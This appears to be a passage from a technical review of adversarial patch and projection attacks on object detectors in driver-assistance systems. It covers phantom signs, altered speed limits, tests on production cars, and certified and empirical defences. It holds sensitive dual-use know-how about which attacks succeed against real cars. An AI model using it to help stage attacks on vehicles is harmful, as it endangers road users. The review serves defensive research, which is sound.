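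Here, an attack counts as successful if the detector confidently reports a false vehicle in a frame. Shuvo and Hossain assumed that the car would then brake, and they used this assumption in a separate traffic simulation where braking cars also send emergency messages to others. With 120 vehicles, the resulting congestion increased the peak age of safety messages by 89%, from 170 to 321 milliseconds.

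At 30 to 40 miles per hour, the car reaches the picture only 0.4 to 0.6 seconds after the first false detection. Shuvo and Hossain argue that this is too short for a safe manoeuvre and forces the car to brake hard. However, with H = 4 at 20 frames per second, confirmation takes 0.2 seconds, which leaves at most 0.4 seconds for braking. Even at a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car would lose only 3.2 m/s, or about 12 km/h, before it reached the picture.

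### Which error does the most harm

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha and colleagues chose a loss that trains their corner patch to hide objects because they consider false positives a poor attack in practice. They argue that, for a self-driving car, missing pedestrians can be more harmful than detecting many false ones, but they do not test this.

The argument for taking phantom objects just as seriously is that they endanger the traffic behind the car. Shuvo and Hossain warn that hard braking can cause rear-end collisions. Jia et al. and Ma et al. treat a needless emergency stop as an attack goal, along with a crash into the vehicle ahead.

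The danger from a phantom object depends largely on how long the car brakes for it. Suppose two cars drive at 13.4 m/s (30 miles per hour), one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car makes a full emergency stop and both brake equally hard, the second car hits it, because the gap is only 13.4 metres and the second car travels 20.1 metres before braking. If the first car brakes for just 0.4 seconds at 8 m/s² and then holds its speed, the gap shrinks by about 4 metres before the second driver reacts, and the cars don't collide. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian in its path, it can hit them however far behind the next car is.

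A human driver may not be able to cancel the braking in time either. The closed-loop tests in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) use a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which is several times as long as the road art is in effect.

| Error | Likely behaviour of the car | Most direct evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom object or sign | Needless braking or a stop | Stops in 5 of 10 simulated runs, but also in 3 of 10 with a plain flower |
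| Box shifted into the lane | Emergency stop | 91.3% of simulated runs with injected tracks |
| Box shifted out of the lane | Late braking or none | Collisions in 71.3% of simulated runs with injected tracks |
| Wrong label | Depends on the two classes | The Audi that drove towards a red light, without a success rate |
| Delay | Late braking | Failure to respond to a stalled car at a delay of 0.27 seconds, also in simulation |

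A shifted box can make a car brake needlessly or brake late, and both simulations that compare the two found needless braking easier to produce. The second is *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), which falsifies the lidar data that cars share and uses no patch. In CARLA, making a vehicle appear to be in the lane caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads and slowed the car by an average of 11.7 km/h within a second. Making a stopped vehicle appear to be out of the lane was more dangerous but worked less often, delaying braking in 4 of 10 cases. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and to 0.1 in the worst case.

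A wrong label usually leaves the object's detected position in the lane unchanged, so the error matters most when the label determines what the car must do, as with a traffic light or a speed limit sign.

False boxes add to the tracker's processing time, and slower perception also makes the tracker take longer to confirm an object. If perception slows from 20 frames per second to 5, confirming an object with H = 4 takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.2. In a test of this kind in *AdROD* (2026), a simulated car approaches a stop sign with a SysAdv patch while perception runs more slowly than the 20 Hz control loop.

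Surveillance operators often want the tracks themselves, whereas a driving system uses them to control a vehicle. A false box could add a person to a count, and a hijacked track could show someone walking in the wrong direction. *PapMOT* (2025) introduces a physical patch attack on trackers in pedestrian scenes and leaves driving to future work.

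## Tests on production cars and false detections observed on the road

Tests on production cars are usually black-box, and researchers cannot see the detector's boxes or confidence scores. They watch the dashboard or the car's behaviour, so each drive past a sign gives a single yes-or-no result. However, these tests include the real camera, tracker and control software, which the simulated drives only imitated.

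### Plain pictures on billboards and roads

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed pictures of objects to two driver-assistance systems, the Autopilot of a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver. When they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. It also braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. The Mobileye issued false notifications about both projected signs and signs on the billboard. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), a drone projected the sign.

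The images in these experiments were ordinary pictures that Nassi and colleagues had not optimised against any network, as they would an adversarial patch. They call them phantoms because they have no depth. A detector that reports a stop sign in a picture of a stop sign is doing roughly what it was trained to do. The failure comes later, when the system treats the picture as a real object. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what a false detection can make a car do, but weak evidence that a meaningless pattern would fool the same cars.

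The sign was visible for 0.125 seconds, or two to four frames at 20 to 30 frames per second. A tracker with the recommended confirmation time of 0.2 seconds would have ignored it. The Tesla reacted to it, so Autopilot either confirmed objects faster than that or handled signs separately.

Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes for an object that the camera detects even if the radar and ultrasonic sensors do not. They emailed their findings to Tesla and Mobileye between early May and 19 October. Their project page includes no reply from either company, so the existence of this policy is still a guess.

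### Altered speed limit signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The altered signs, made without access to the model's weights, consistently fooled a production car in real driving.

In the better-known test, described in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee used a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. Adversarial stickers made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then found that a small piece of black tape on one digit had the same effect. Fortune (2020) reported that, with cruise control on, the car accelerated and the driver slowed it safely.

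The tape was not an optimised patch, and a 3 already resembles an 8, so this was probably one of the easier labels to change. The error could still have been serious, because the cruise control used the number without checking whether it was plausible for the road.

The researchers could not reproduce the result with the latest Mobileye camera, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*. The newest Teslas at the time no longer used Mobileye technology and did not appear to read signs.

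McAfee said that the issue was not a serious risk to motorists. Fox Business' *Tesla Model S tricked into accelerating 50 mph by security researchers* reported that Tesla and Mobileye were grateful for the research but had expressed no plans to address the issue on the existing platform. Tesla did not immediately answer the outlet's request for comment. In a statement in Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), a company, probably Mobileye, argued that autonomous vehicles will not rely on sensing alone and will also use data such as crowd-sourced maps. This argument concerns future systems and does not dispute what happened in the 2016 cars.

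### Published attacks on four recent cars

A test on one car cannot show how common a weakness is. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from different brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the security conference NDSS 2025. They disclose only that the four are among these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Two of the four could read stop signs and three could read speed limits.

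Wang and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: those of Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia, Lu and colleagues, who printed the Chinese speed limit signs. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them, and their versions did about as well as the published ones or better on the original detectors. They tested only attacks that hide a sign. Two source detectors per attack and five pairs of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and they tested each one in three drives.

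| Car and sign | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 |

The two successful combinations, one with Eykholt and colleagues' attack and one with Zhao and colleagues', worked on all three drives. All others failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers report for transfer to other detectors. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed production car in the original paper, but it failed on all four cars in these tests.

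Three failures in three drives do not rule out an attack that works some of the time. An attack with a 63% success rate would still fail all three drives in about 5% of such tests. But the results across 28 combinations are clear enough to show that these attacks did not transfer reliably to the cars.

It is less certain how far this extends to other cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts all sales of five brands, but the researchers tested only four of them, with one model each. If Toyota, the largest of the five, was the untested brand, the share falls to about 19%, which still assumes that every model of a brand uses the same system.

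Wang and colleagues informed all four manufacturers and agreed with them not to reveal which car was which. The agreement protects owners of the vulnerable car, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether its maker has since fixed the fault.

### How a remembered sign changes the outcome

One likely reason for the failures is that most of the cars store the signs they detect. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded in every run as if the sign were still there, but Car 1 did not. Ordinary trackers keep an object for about three seconds at most, whereas these three cars stored the sign and its location until they had passed it, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation.

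To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work during the entire approach. To create a phantom sign, it has to work only once. Suppose that the approach consists of m periods, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and that an attack succeeds in each with probability x. Then the chances of success are

hiding:  xᵐ  and  phantom:  1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and the phantom 97%, although a conventional average over frames would give both attacks 50%. The number of periods is

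m = d / (v · t)

where d is the distance from which the car can read the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to store a sign.

In this formula, an attack's chance of success depends heavily on the car's speed. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. If the car can read a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it, m is about 13 at that speed and about 2 at 30 mph. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of the periods would succeed about 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. Some of the 28 failures might therefore have been successes at normal speed.

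Because successes and failures tend to come in runs, real phantoms should do somewhat worse than the formula predicts and hiding attacks somewhat better.

Wang and colleagues let x vary with distance in the formula and applied it to printed copies of Zhao and colleagues' stop sign attacks. They measured the frame-by-frame rates on open detectors and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

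| Detector | Sign hidden, average over frames | Sign hidden, with memory | Phantom sign, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used to make the print | 87.1% | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Six others, average | 38.9% | 12.4% | 64.2% |

On the detector used to make the prints, the phantom appeared in about a third as many frames as the hiding attack worked in, but with memory it succeeded almost twice as often as the hiding attack. Memory also reduces the benefit of refining a phantom. Zhao and colleagues' nested design raised the average share of frames in which another phantom stop sign appeared by 22 percentage points, but its calculated success rate with memory rose only from 98.2% to 100%. All these figures are predictions from open detectors, because the study did not show phantom signs to the four cars.

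When a patch makes a car mislabel a sign, the effect depends on which reading the car keeps. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at long range, when the car first detects the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, the car uses the last reading before it passes a speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues leave this question to future work.

### Phantom signs on production cars

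In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato et al. (2024) printed images from text-to-image generators, and a Tesla Model 3 detected 73% of them as stop signs. The images came from text prompts and were not optimised against a detector. Some images of this type also look like stop signs to people, which makes the car's mistake easier to understand.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), from the group behind ControlLoc, added such an optimisation in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their attack, DiffSign, makes prints that resemble logos or street art. They tested it on two production cars from leading brands, using a false 5 km/h limit on both and a false "Children Crossing" warning on one. They placed the prints in front of the car or to the side and drove past ten times in each set-up. An observer in the back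 seat counted a success when the sign appeared on the car's display, which happened in 97% of runs.

In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign prints contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs, so most people would not make the same mistake as the car. The account of the car test does not mention a control with an ordinary logo of similar shape and colours, so it does not show how much of the 97% is due to the optimisation.

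Getting a car to display a false sign also does not show that the sign would trigger an emergency stop. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where the car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs and for Zhao and colleagues' in none. They attribute the difference to range. In a physical comparison, the detector recognised their print from as far as 30 metres and the older one from only about 15. Range also limits how much memory can help an attacker, because a late detection is enough to display a false speed limit but may come too late to make a car stop. The cars in the NDSS study displayed speed limits only as they passed the sign.

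The gap between 97% here and 6.67% in the NDSS study is probably due largely to the studies' different goals, but the cars, prints and driving conditions also differed. Ma and colleagues withhold the car brands because of their disclosure to the manufacturers, so nobody else can tell whether the two studies tested any of the same cars.

### False braking without an attacker

Cars also brake for no visible reason in ordinary traffic. In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into what drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) counts 354 complaints over nine months about Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. (The closing document gives 314 for the same date.)

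NHTSA closed the inquiry, which by then covered 695,000 cars, on 29 June 2026 without requiring action from Tesla. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a typical case in which a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane. The document lists no crashes, injuries or deaths.

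Such brief braking would not be expected to cause collisions, and none were recorded. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, a loss of 20 mph (8.9 m/s) shrinks the gap by 8.9 × 1.5 ≈ 13 metres. At 65 mph, a car one second behind has a gap of 29 metres, which is enough for this loss of speed, but a full stop would require a gap of 44 metres. The NHTSA record is therefore reassuring about brief braking, but it contains no example of the complete stop that Nassi and colleagues caused with a billboard.

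It also does not establish that a detector reported phantom objects. NHTSA found that some of the data were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which would make false detections a plausible cause. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the braking. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity affects such numbers, since complaints had risen around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media reports.

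NHTSA closed the case, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" as one reason, but says the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists. The Brake Report (2026) mentions a 2025 Australian class action that alleges the same defect in roughly 10,000 cars.

Software updates can also quickly make tests on production cars outdated. Nassi and colleagues tested Teslas before the company switched to cameras alone, so their 2020 results may no longer hold for newer cars of the same model.

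Researchers staged all the successful attacks described here, and these tests and records include no confirmed case of malicious use on a public road. In 2020, Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of threat research, told Dark Reading that his team was not saying attackers were likely to drive cars off the road. The tests and records cannot rule out malicious use, however, because a driver targeted with a phantom would probably report sudden braking with nothing ahead, as in the complaints to NHTSA, and a projected picture would leave no evidence at the scene.

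## Tests of defences and what can be proved

Most defences against adversarial patches are designed to stop attacks that hide objects from the detector. The same defence may do nothing against a patch that makes the detector report a false stop sign, or may even help the attacker. Published results also depend heavily on whether the attacker could adapt, meaning that they knew the defence and optimised the patch against both it and the detector. For example, Saha and colleagues' patch-spotting network failed against such an attacker.

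### Finding the patch and covering it

The most common defence leaves the detector unchanged and cleans the image first. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to mark each pixel as patch or not patch, then blacks out the marked area before passing the image to the detector. Blacking out the patch also stops it from affecting distant objects through the detector's receptive field.

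The marking network trains partly on patches optimised to fool the network itself. A second step then fills gaps in its mask, assuming that the patch is a square of side s. If S is the network's mask, the program adds every such square Q for which

( number of pixels where S and Q differ ) / s² ≤ γ

With γ = 0.1 and a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the final mask is proven to cover the patch even if the network gets 1,000 pixels wrong. The proof does not limit how many pixels an attacker can make the network get wrong.

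On 1,000 COCO images, a patch of this size lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 49.0% to 14.4%. With the defence, mAP was 45.0% under the same attack and 44.0% under an attack adapted to the defence. The defence did not lower accuracy on clean images. With JPEG compression, a much simpler defence, mAP was 37.2% under the ordinary attack but only 18.0% under an adaptive one.

These attacks raised the detector's loss, so the scores mix missed objects with false ones. Liu and colleagues tested phantoms separately, using the APRICOT photographs. They trained the marking network on 873 photographs and tested the defence on the other 138. Faster R-CNN reported a patch's intended class in 11 of the 138 (7.97%) without the defence and 3 (2.17%) with it. The patches were older than the defence, so nobody could have adapted them to it.

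A network trained on patches may miss kinds that were not in its training data. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, therefore trained their defence, NutNet, only on ordinary images. NutNet cuts an image into blocks, passes each through a small autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, also used in APRICOT's baselines), and masks the blocks that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. The training also limits the autoencoder's ability to rebuild anything but ordinary image content, to make it harder for an attacker to find a patch that it rebuilds well.

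The NutNet paper reports tests on six detectors against both hiding and phantom attacks. For phantom attacks, it counts a box on the patch as correct, so a lower average precision (AP) means a better defence. NutNet lowered this AP from 80.1% to 2.0%, and raised AP under hiding attacks from 49.3% to 72.6%. It reduced clean accuracy by 0.4% and increased processing time by 8%. The paper also reports that NutNet withstood an adaptive attack.

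Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, re-tested NutNet and ten other defences, mainly on patches that hide people. For a phantom test in the supplement, they used Zhao and colleagues' method to make a patch that YOLOv2 detects as a person, and pasted it at random positions into images without people.

The table includes three other defences. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021) adds an extra class called "patch" to the detector. NAPGuard is a separate detector trained to find patches. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searches for regions that do not belong to their surroundings, whatever the patch looks like. All values are AP for "person" in per cent. High values are good in the first two columns and bad in the last three.

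| Defence | No patch, 11 detectors | Hiding patches, 11 detectors | Phantom, YOLOv2 | Phantom, YOLOv3 | Phantom, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | 35.43 | 23.36 | 10.59 |
| Segment and Complete | 92.70 | 60.88 | 18.23 | 24.07 | 6.20 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 | 35.13 | 25.84 | 13.25 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
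| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adversarial YOLO doubled AP under hiding attacks but had no effect on phantoms. Zheng and colleagues explain that its patch detector can still recognise pedestrians, so it labels the phantom patch "person" instead of "patch". Segment and Complete halved the phantom's AP on YOLOv2 but did not reduce it on YOLOv3.

The perfect scores of PAD and NutNet should be read with caution because the phantom images contain no people, so a defence that blacks out half the picture loses nothing in this test. Both defences tend to mistake background for patches, and in photographs of printed patches PAD often mistook people for patches. NutNet lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.3 points here, far more than in its own paper. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving. NAPGuard removed nearly all the phantoms with almost no loss of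 clean accuracy, but the supplement describes no adaptive attacker for the phantom test.

An adaptive attacker could change these results considerably. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested several of the same defences on Faster R-CNN against hiding patches optimised to defeat the defence. The table compares their AP for "person" with the values from Zheng and colleagues, whose attackers ignored the defence. It also includes Jedi, which masks regions with unusually high entropy (roughly, very irregular texture), and LGS, which detects abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

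| Defence | Attacker ignores it | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% |
| LGS | 80.6% | 24.1% |
| Adversarial YOLO | 72.8% | 39.0% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Segment and Complete | 65.8% | 57.1% |

The columns come from different images and attacks, and Zheng and colleagues changed how LGS fills the regions it finds, so small differences between columns mean little. But NAPGuard loses its lead, and LGS scores lower than using no defence. Jedi holds up best. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because most patches need high entropy, so an attacker who removes it also weakens the patch.

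In one set of adaptive tests, PAD was hardly affected, while Segment and Complete was easy to bypass. However, the testers could not compute gradients through PAD's segmentation model, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings instead. PAD may have held up because this attack was weaker.

*AntiStyler*, a newer method, masks pixels with a "random" style typical of adversarial patterns and is meant to run in real time. Such methods can detect little in a phantom that looks natural, such as AdvRoad's imitation of road surface or a plain picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

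### Defensive patches placed in the image

In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) add their own patches to the image. Their method relies on the observation that a patch rarely erases an object completely. A hidden person usually leaves a candidate box that scores above 0.05 but too low for the detector to report. Members of the group had already proposed methods for detecting patched objects in *We Can Always Catch You* (2021).

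The program pastes a "canary", for example a small picture of a zebra, next to each such box. Feng and colleagues optimise the canary so that the detector finds it in ordinary images but misses it when an adversarial patch is nearby. If the detector misses the canary, the program raises an alarm. A second type, the "woodpecker", counteracts the patch, and the program raises an alarm if a new person appears in the output after it adds the woodpecker.

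Feng and colleagues tested the method on hiding attacks and on attacks that relabel people, including the camouflage that makes a detector label a person as a dog. It takes about 0.1 seconds per image, or three frames at 30 frames per second. The program picks the canary and its position at random to make it harder for attackers to adapt. On 688 examples, adaptive attackers could not bypass the defence completely, though they may have partly succeeded.

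This design can miss a phantom on an empty wall, because the phantom's box is already above the threshold and may not suppress any other object. If the program finds no weak candidate box, it adds no canary and treats the image as harmless.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector itself and adds no work at run time. In Saha and colleagues' experiments on corner patches it did worse than no defence. Li and colleagues got much better results by combining two kinds of disturbance. During training, their program puts a patch at a random place inside an object's box, with a side of

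s = λ · √( w² + h² ),  with  λ = √2 / 5

where w and h are the box's width and height. For a square box, the patch covers 16% of the area. The program divides it into 64 pieces and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes do the most damage. It also adds faint noise of at most 4/255 to the whole image.

The noise was essential. On Faster R-CNN, training with patches alone gave an AP of 35.4% against an adaptive hiding patch, slightly below the undefended detector's 37.3%. Adding the noise raised AP to 72.8%, and selecting pieces by gradient raised it further to 77.6%. Against clothing covered in adversarial texture, the method raised AP from 0.2% to 60.2%, while none of the patch-removal defences exceeded 6%. Clean accuracy on the same person dataset fell from 96.2% to 95.4%.

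All but one of these attacks hide people. The exception is an untargeted patch tested on objects of every COCO class, and its results do not separate phantom objects from missed ones.

After a detector is retrained to resist adversarial patches, an attacker can optimise new patches against it. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, repeated this cycle several times with YOLOv10. In each round they optimised new patches to hide people from the current detector, then retrained it with those patches on about a quarter of the people in its training images. They measured the damage as the difference in AP between plain grey patches and adversarial ones, which excludes the effect of merely covering part of a person.

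When each training round used one new patch and none of the older ones, the average loss across all pairings of patch and detector was 0.10, from a level of 0.52. When each round used three new patches, some retrained detectors did worse against the previous round's patches than their predecessors had. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set removed this problem. Later detectors were generally more robust, but new patches still did damage, and clean AP fell by about 0.01. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. They call for caution because they tested only one class and other settings might produce stronger patches.

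Training a detector to resist patches that hide objects could also make phantoms easier to create. Bayer and colleagues warn that if too many training images show a patch on a person, the detector may come to treat the patch as part of the person and report more false positives. A defender who worries about phantoms should therefore also train on images of patches over empty background, labelled as containing no object. The retraining that made AdvRoad's posters less effective did roughly this.

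### A guarantee that an object is not hidden

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can succeed, however the attacker adapts. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) provides such a proof for hiding attacks by running the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part covered.

Let x be the clean image, x′ the same image with a patch, and maskⱼ(x) the image with region j blacked out. If region j covers the whole patch, nothing of the patch remains, so

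maskⱼ(x′) = maskⱼ(x)  and therefore  D( maskⱼ(x′) ) = D( maskⱼ(x) )

where D is the detector's output. Now keep every box that the detector reports under any mask. If it finds a pedestrian in the clean image with region j covered, it will find the same pedestrian in the attacked image, and the final list will contain the box. The proof requires that this hold for every place where the patch could be: some mask must cover that place and still leave enough of the pedestrian to recognise. Researchers can check the condition on clean images without running a single attack.

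The condition is easy to meet if the patch is on a wall to the right of the pedestrian, since covering the right side of the image hides the patch but not the pedestrian. If the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, the detector may have to recognise the person from the legs. *ObjectSeeker* therefore evaluates patches on the object separately from patches far from it, and excludes patches that cover the object entirely.

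ObjectSeeker divides the image with vertical and horizontal lines and covers first one side of each line and then the other. These masks do not depend on the patch's exact shape or position, so the defender does not need to know them. With 30 lines in each direction, this gives 120 masked images, and a detector that takes 10 milliseconds per image would need 1.2 seconds to process them one by one. To remove two patches in different places, ObjectSeeker would have to combine masks, and 120 masks form 7,140 pairs.

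*DetectorGuard* (2021) reaches a guarantee through small receptive fields. Next to the ordinary detector it runs a classifier whose local scores each depend on only a small part of the image, and turns these scores into a map of where objects seem to be. A patch p pixels wide can change at most

⌈ ( p + r − 1 ) / s ⌉

positions of the map in each direction, where r is the width of the receptive field, s the spacing of the positions, and the brackets mean rounding up. For p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, that is 8 positions each way, or 64 in total. If the map still indicates an object where the detector reports no box, the system raises an alarm. An attacker cannot hide a certified object without triggering it, but the alarm doesn't restore the missing box. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), the defence costs less than 1% of clean performance on PASCAL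 VOC, COCO and KITTI.

Zheng and colleagues tested defences against one hiding patch on YOLOv3. AP was 32.2% without a defence, 68.5% with DetectorGuard, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. The attacker did not adapt to any of the defences. This favours NutNet, because adaptation can lower its AP but cannot remove an object covered by a certified defence such as DetectorGuard or ObjectSeeker.

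Hiding dominates the tests of all these defences.

| Defence | Attack goals tested | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | Any error (digital), phantoms (APRICOT), hiding | Yes for digital errors and hiding, no for phantoms |
| NutNet | Hiding, phantoms | Yes in its own paper, no in the phantom re-test |
| PAD | Hiding, phantoms | For hiding, without gradients; no for phantoms |
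| NAPGuard | Hiding, phantoms | Yes for hiding, no for phantoms |
| Adversarial YOLO | Hiding, phantoms | Yes for hiding, no for phantoms |
| Canary and woodpecker | Hiding, wrong labels | Yes |
| PBCAT | Hiding, any error | Yes |
| Repeated retraining of YOLOv10 | Hiding | Yes, with new patches each round |
| DetectorGuard, ObjectSeeker | Hiding | The proof covers every attacker within its limits |

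None of these tests measures shifted boxes separately. Grad-defense, which limits a detector's use of context, and the defences against slowdown address other goals.

### Why the same rule lets phantoms through

Suppose a patch on a blank wall makes the detector report a stop sign. Masks that cover the patch remove the false sign, but most masks leave the patch visible, and the detector may still report the sign in those images. If it does, a rule that keeps every box found under at least one mask will keep the false sign too. This rule even helps the attacker, who needs the sign to appear in only one of 120 masked images. DetectorGuard also misses false signs like this one, because it looks for objects that have no matching box, and a false sign is a box with no matching object.

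The opposite rule would keep a box only if the detector finds it under every mask. At least one mask covers the patch, so this removes the phantom, provided that the detector reports nothing at that spot when the wall is clean. But the rule also deletes a real stop sign if one of the masks hides it from the detector.

Any guarantee that a detector won't report false objects needs a further assumption, however the defence combines masks. An attacker who controls every pixel of a patch as large as a stop sign can print a picture of one. The camera image may then be identical to one with a real sign, and a detector must give the same output for identical images.

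A defender can assume that the patch is much smaller than the objects that matter. The defender covers one small square of the image at a time, just large enough to contain any allowed patch, and keeps only the boxes that the detector reports at every position of the square. A 20-pixel patch can't produce a false object 80 pixels wide that passes this test, while a real sign of that size should still be detected when any 20-pixel square is covered. However, the test can reject distant signs. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide shrinks to 20 pixels at 37.5 metres, and beyond that distance a single square can cover it completely. Zhao and colleagues' 60-centimetre poster would be too large to meet the assumption.

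The stricter rule also makes hiding objects easier, because it deletes a real object if the patch suppresses it in just one masked image. To provide both guarantees, a system has to keep the two outputs separate. For example, it could slow down for boxes found under any mask and make an emergency stop only for boxes found under all of them.

For wrong labels, keeping every box gives an ambiguous answer. If a patch turns a 40 sign into a 60, the mask that covers the patch may bring back "40", but other masks still give "60", and the final list contains both. A second round of masks can settle the matter if the position of the sign is known:

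1. Cover one region and note the label.
2. Cover each possible second region as well.
3. Accept the label only if it never changes.

PatchCleanser, a certified defence for image classifiers, uses double masking, which relies on the classifier labelling the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. For a 40 mph sign, if the first mask covers the patch, the label is "40" and stays "40" under every second mask. If the first mask misses the patch, a wrong label "60" changes back to "40" once the second mask covers the patch, so the defence rejects "60". The assumption fails if the patch sits on the only part of the sign that distinguishes the labels, as McAfee's tape did on the first digit of a 35 mph sign, because masking the patch can't restore the digit underneath.

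With a detector, the patch can also move the box on which the label depends. If a defence keeps every box, the correct box remains alongside the shifted one, but a tracker may still match the shifted one to its track.

### Checking a detection against other evidence

The other way to rule out phantom objects is to compare the detector's box with something the patch can't change, such as motion (as the defence PercepGuard does), the surrounding scene, or data from a second sensor.

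Motion reveals an object's size. Suppose that a car drives a distance d straight towards a stationary object, whose box grows from h₁ to h₂ pixels in width. With a focal length f, the object's distance D and real width W are

D = d · h₁ / ( h₂ − h₁ )  and  W = h₂ · D / f

If the box grows from 50 to 55 pixels over 2 metres of travel and f is 1,000, the object is 20 metres away and 1.1 metres wide. A box labelled "truck" with that width is almost certainly wrong. A poster 60 centimetres wide that the detector labels a stop sign would pass, because it is nearly the size of a real sign and is also stationary. The estimate is also sensitive to errors. If the detector measures a growth of 4 pixels instead of 5, the estimated distance rises from 20 to 25 metres.

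Tracker hijacking is harder to catch this way because the false movement can look normal. ControlLoc, for example, makes a parked car seem to pull out. A check would have to look for the jump in the car's bounding box at the start of the movement.

Scene context can expose detections that do not fit their location. The Audi in the traffic light tests discarded false lights that did not match its map, but it accepted a wrong colour at the right position. A stored speed limit could have exposed the false 85 mph reading in McAfee's test. These checks are weakest when the map is out of date or the false object is something that moves.

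A lidar measures depth, so it would detect only flat road where a poster makes the camera report a vehicle. It is less useful against a printed stop sign, which is as flat as a real one, and it does not detect the colour of a traffic light.

The asymmetry seen with the masks also applies when the system must decide what to do if its sensors disagree. Requiring both sensors to confirm an object removes phantoms that fool only the camera, but an attacker can then hide a real object by fooling either sensor. Accepting an object from either sensor forces the attacker to fool both to hide it, but lets through phantoms that fool only one. If each sensor independently misses 2% of real pedestrians, a system that requires both to detect a pedestrian misses about 4%, while one that accepts a detection from either misses 0.04%. Nassi and colleagues suspected that the Tesla that braked for a projected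 pedestrian accepted detections from a single sensor. In the DetStorm simulations, the lidar missed the stalled car in the rain. A system that required both sensors to agree would have ignored that car even if the camera had detected it.
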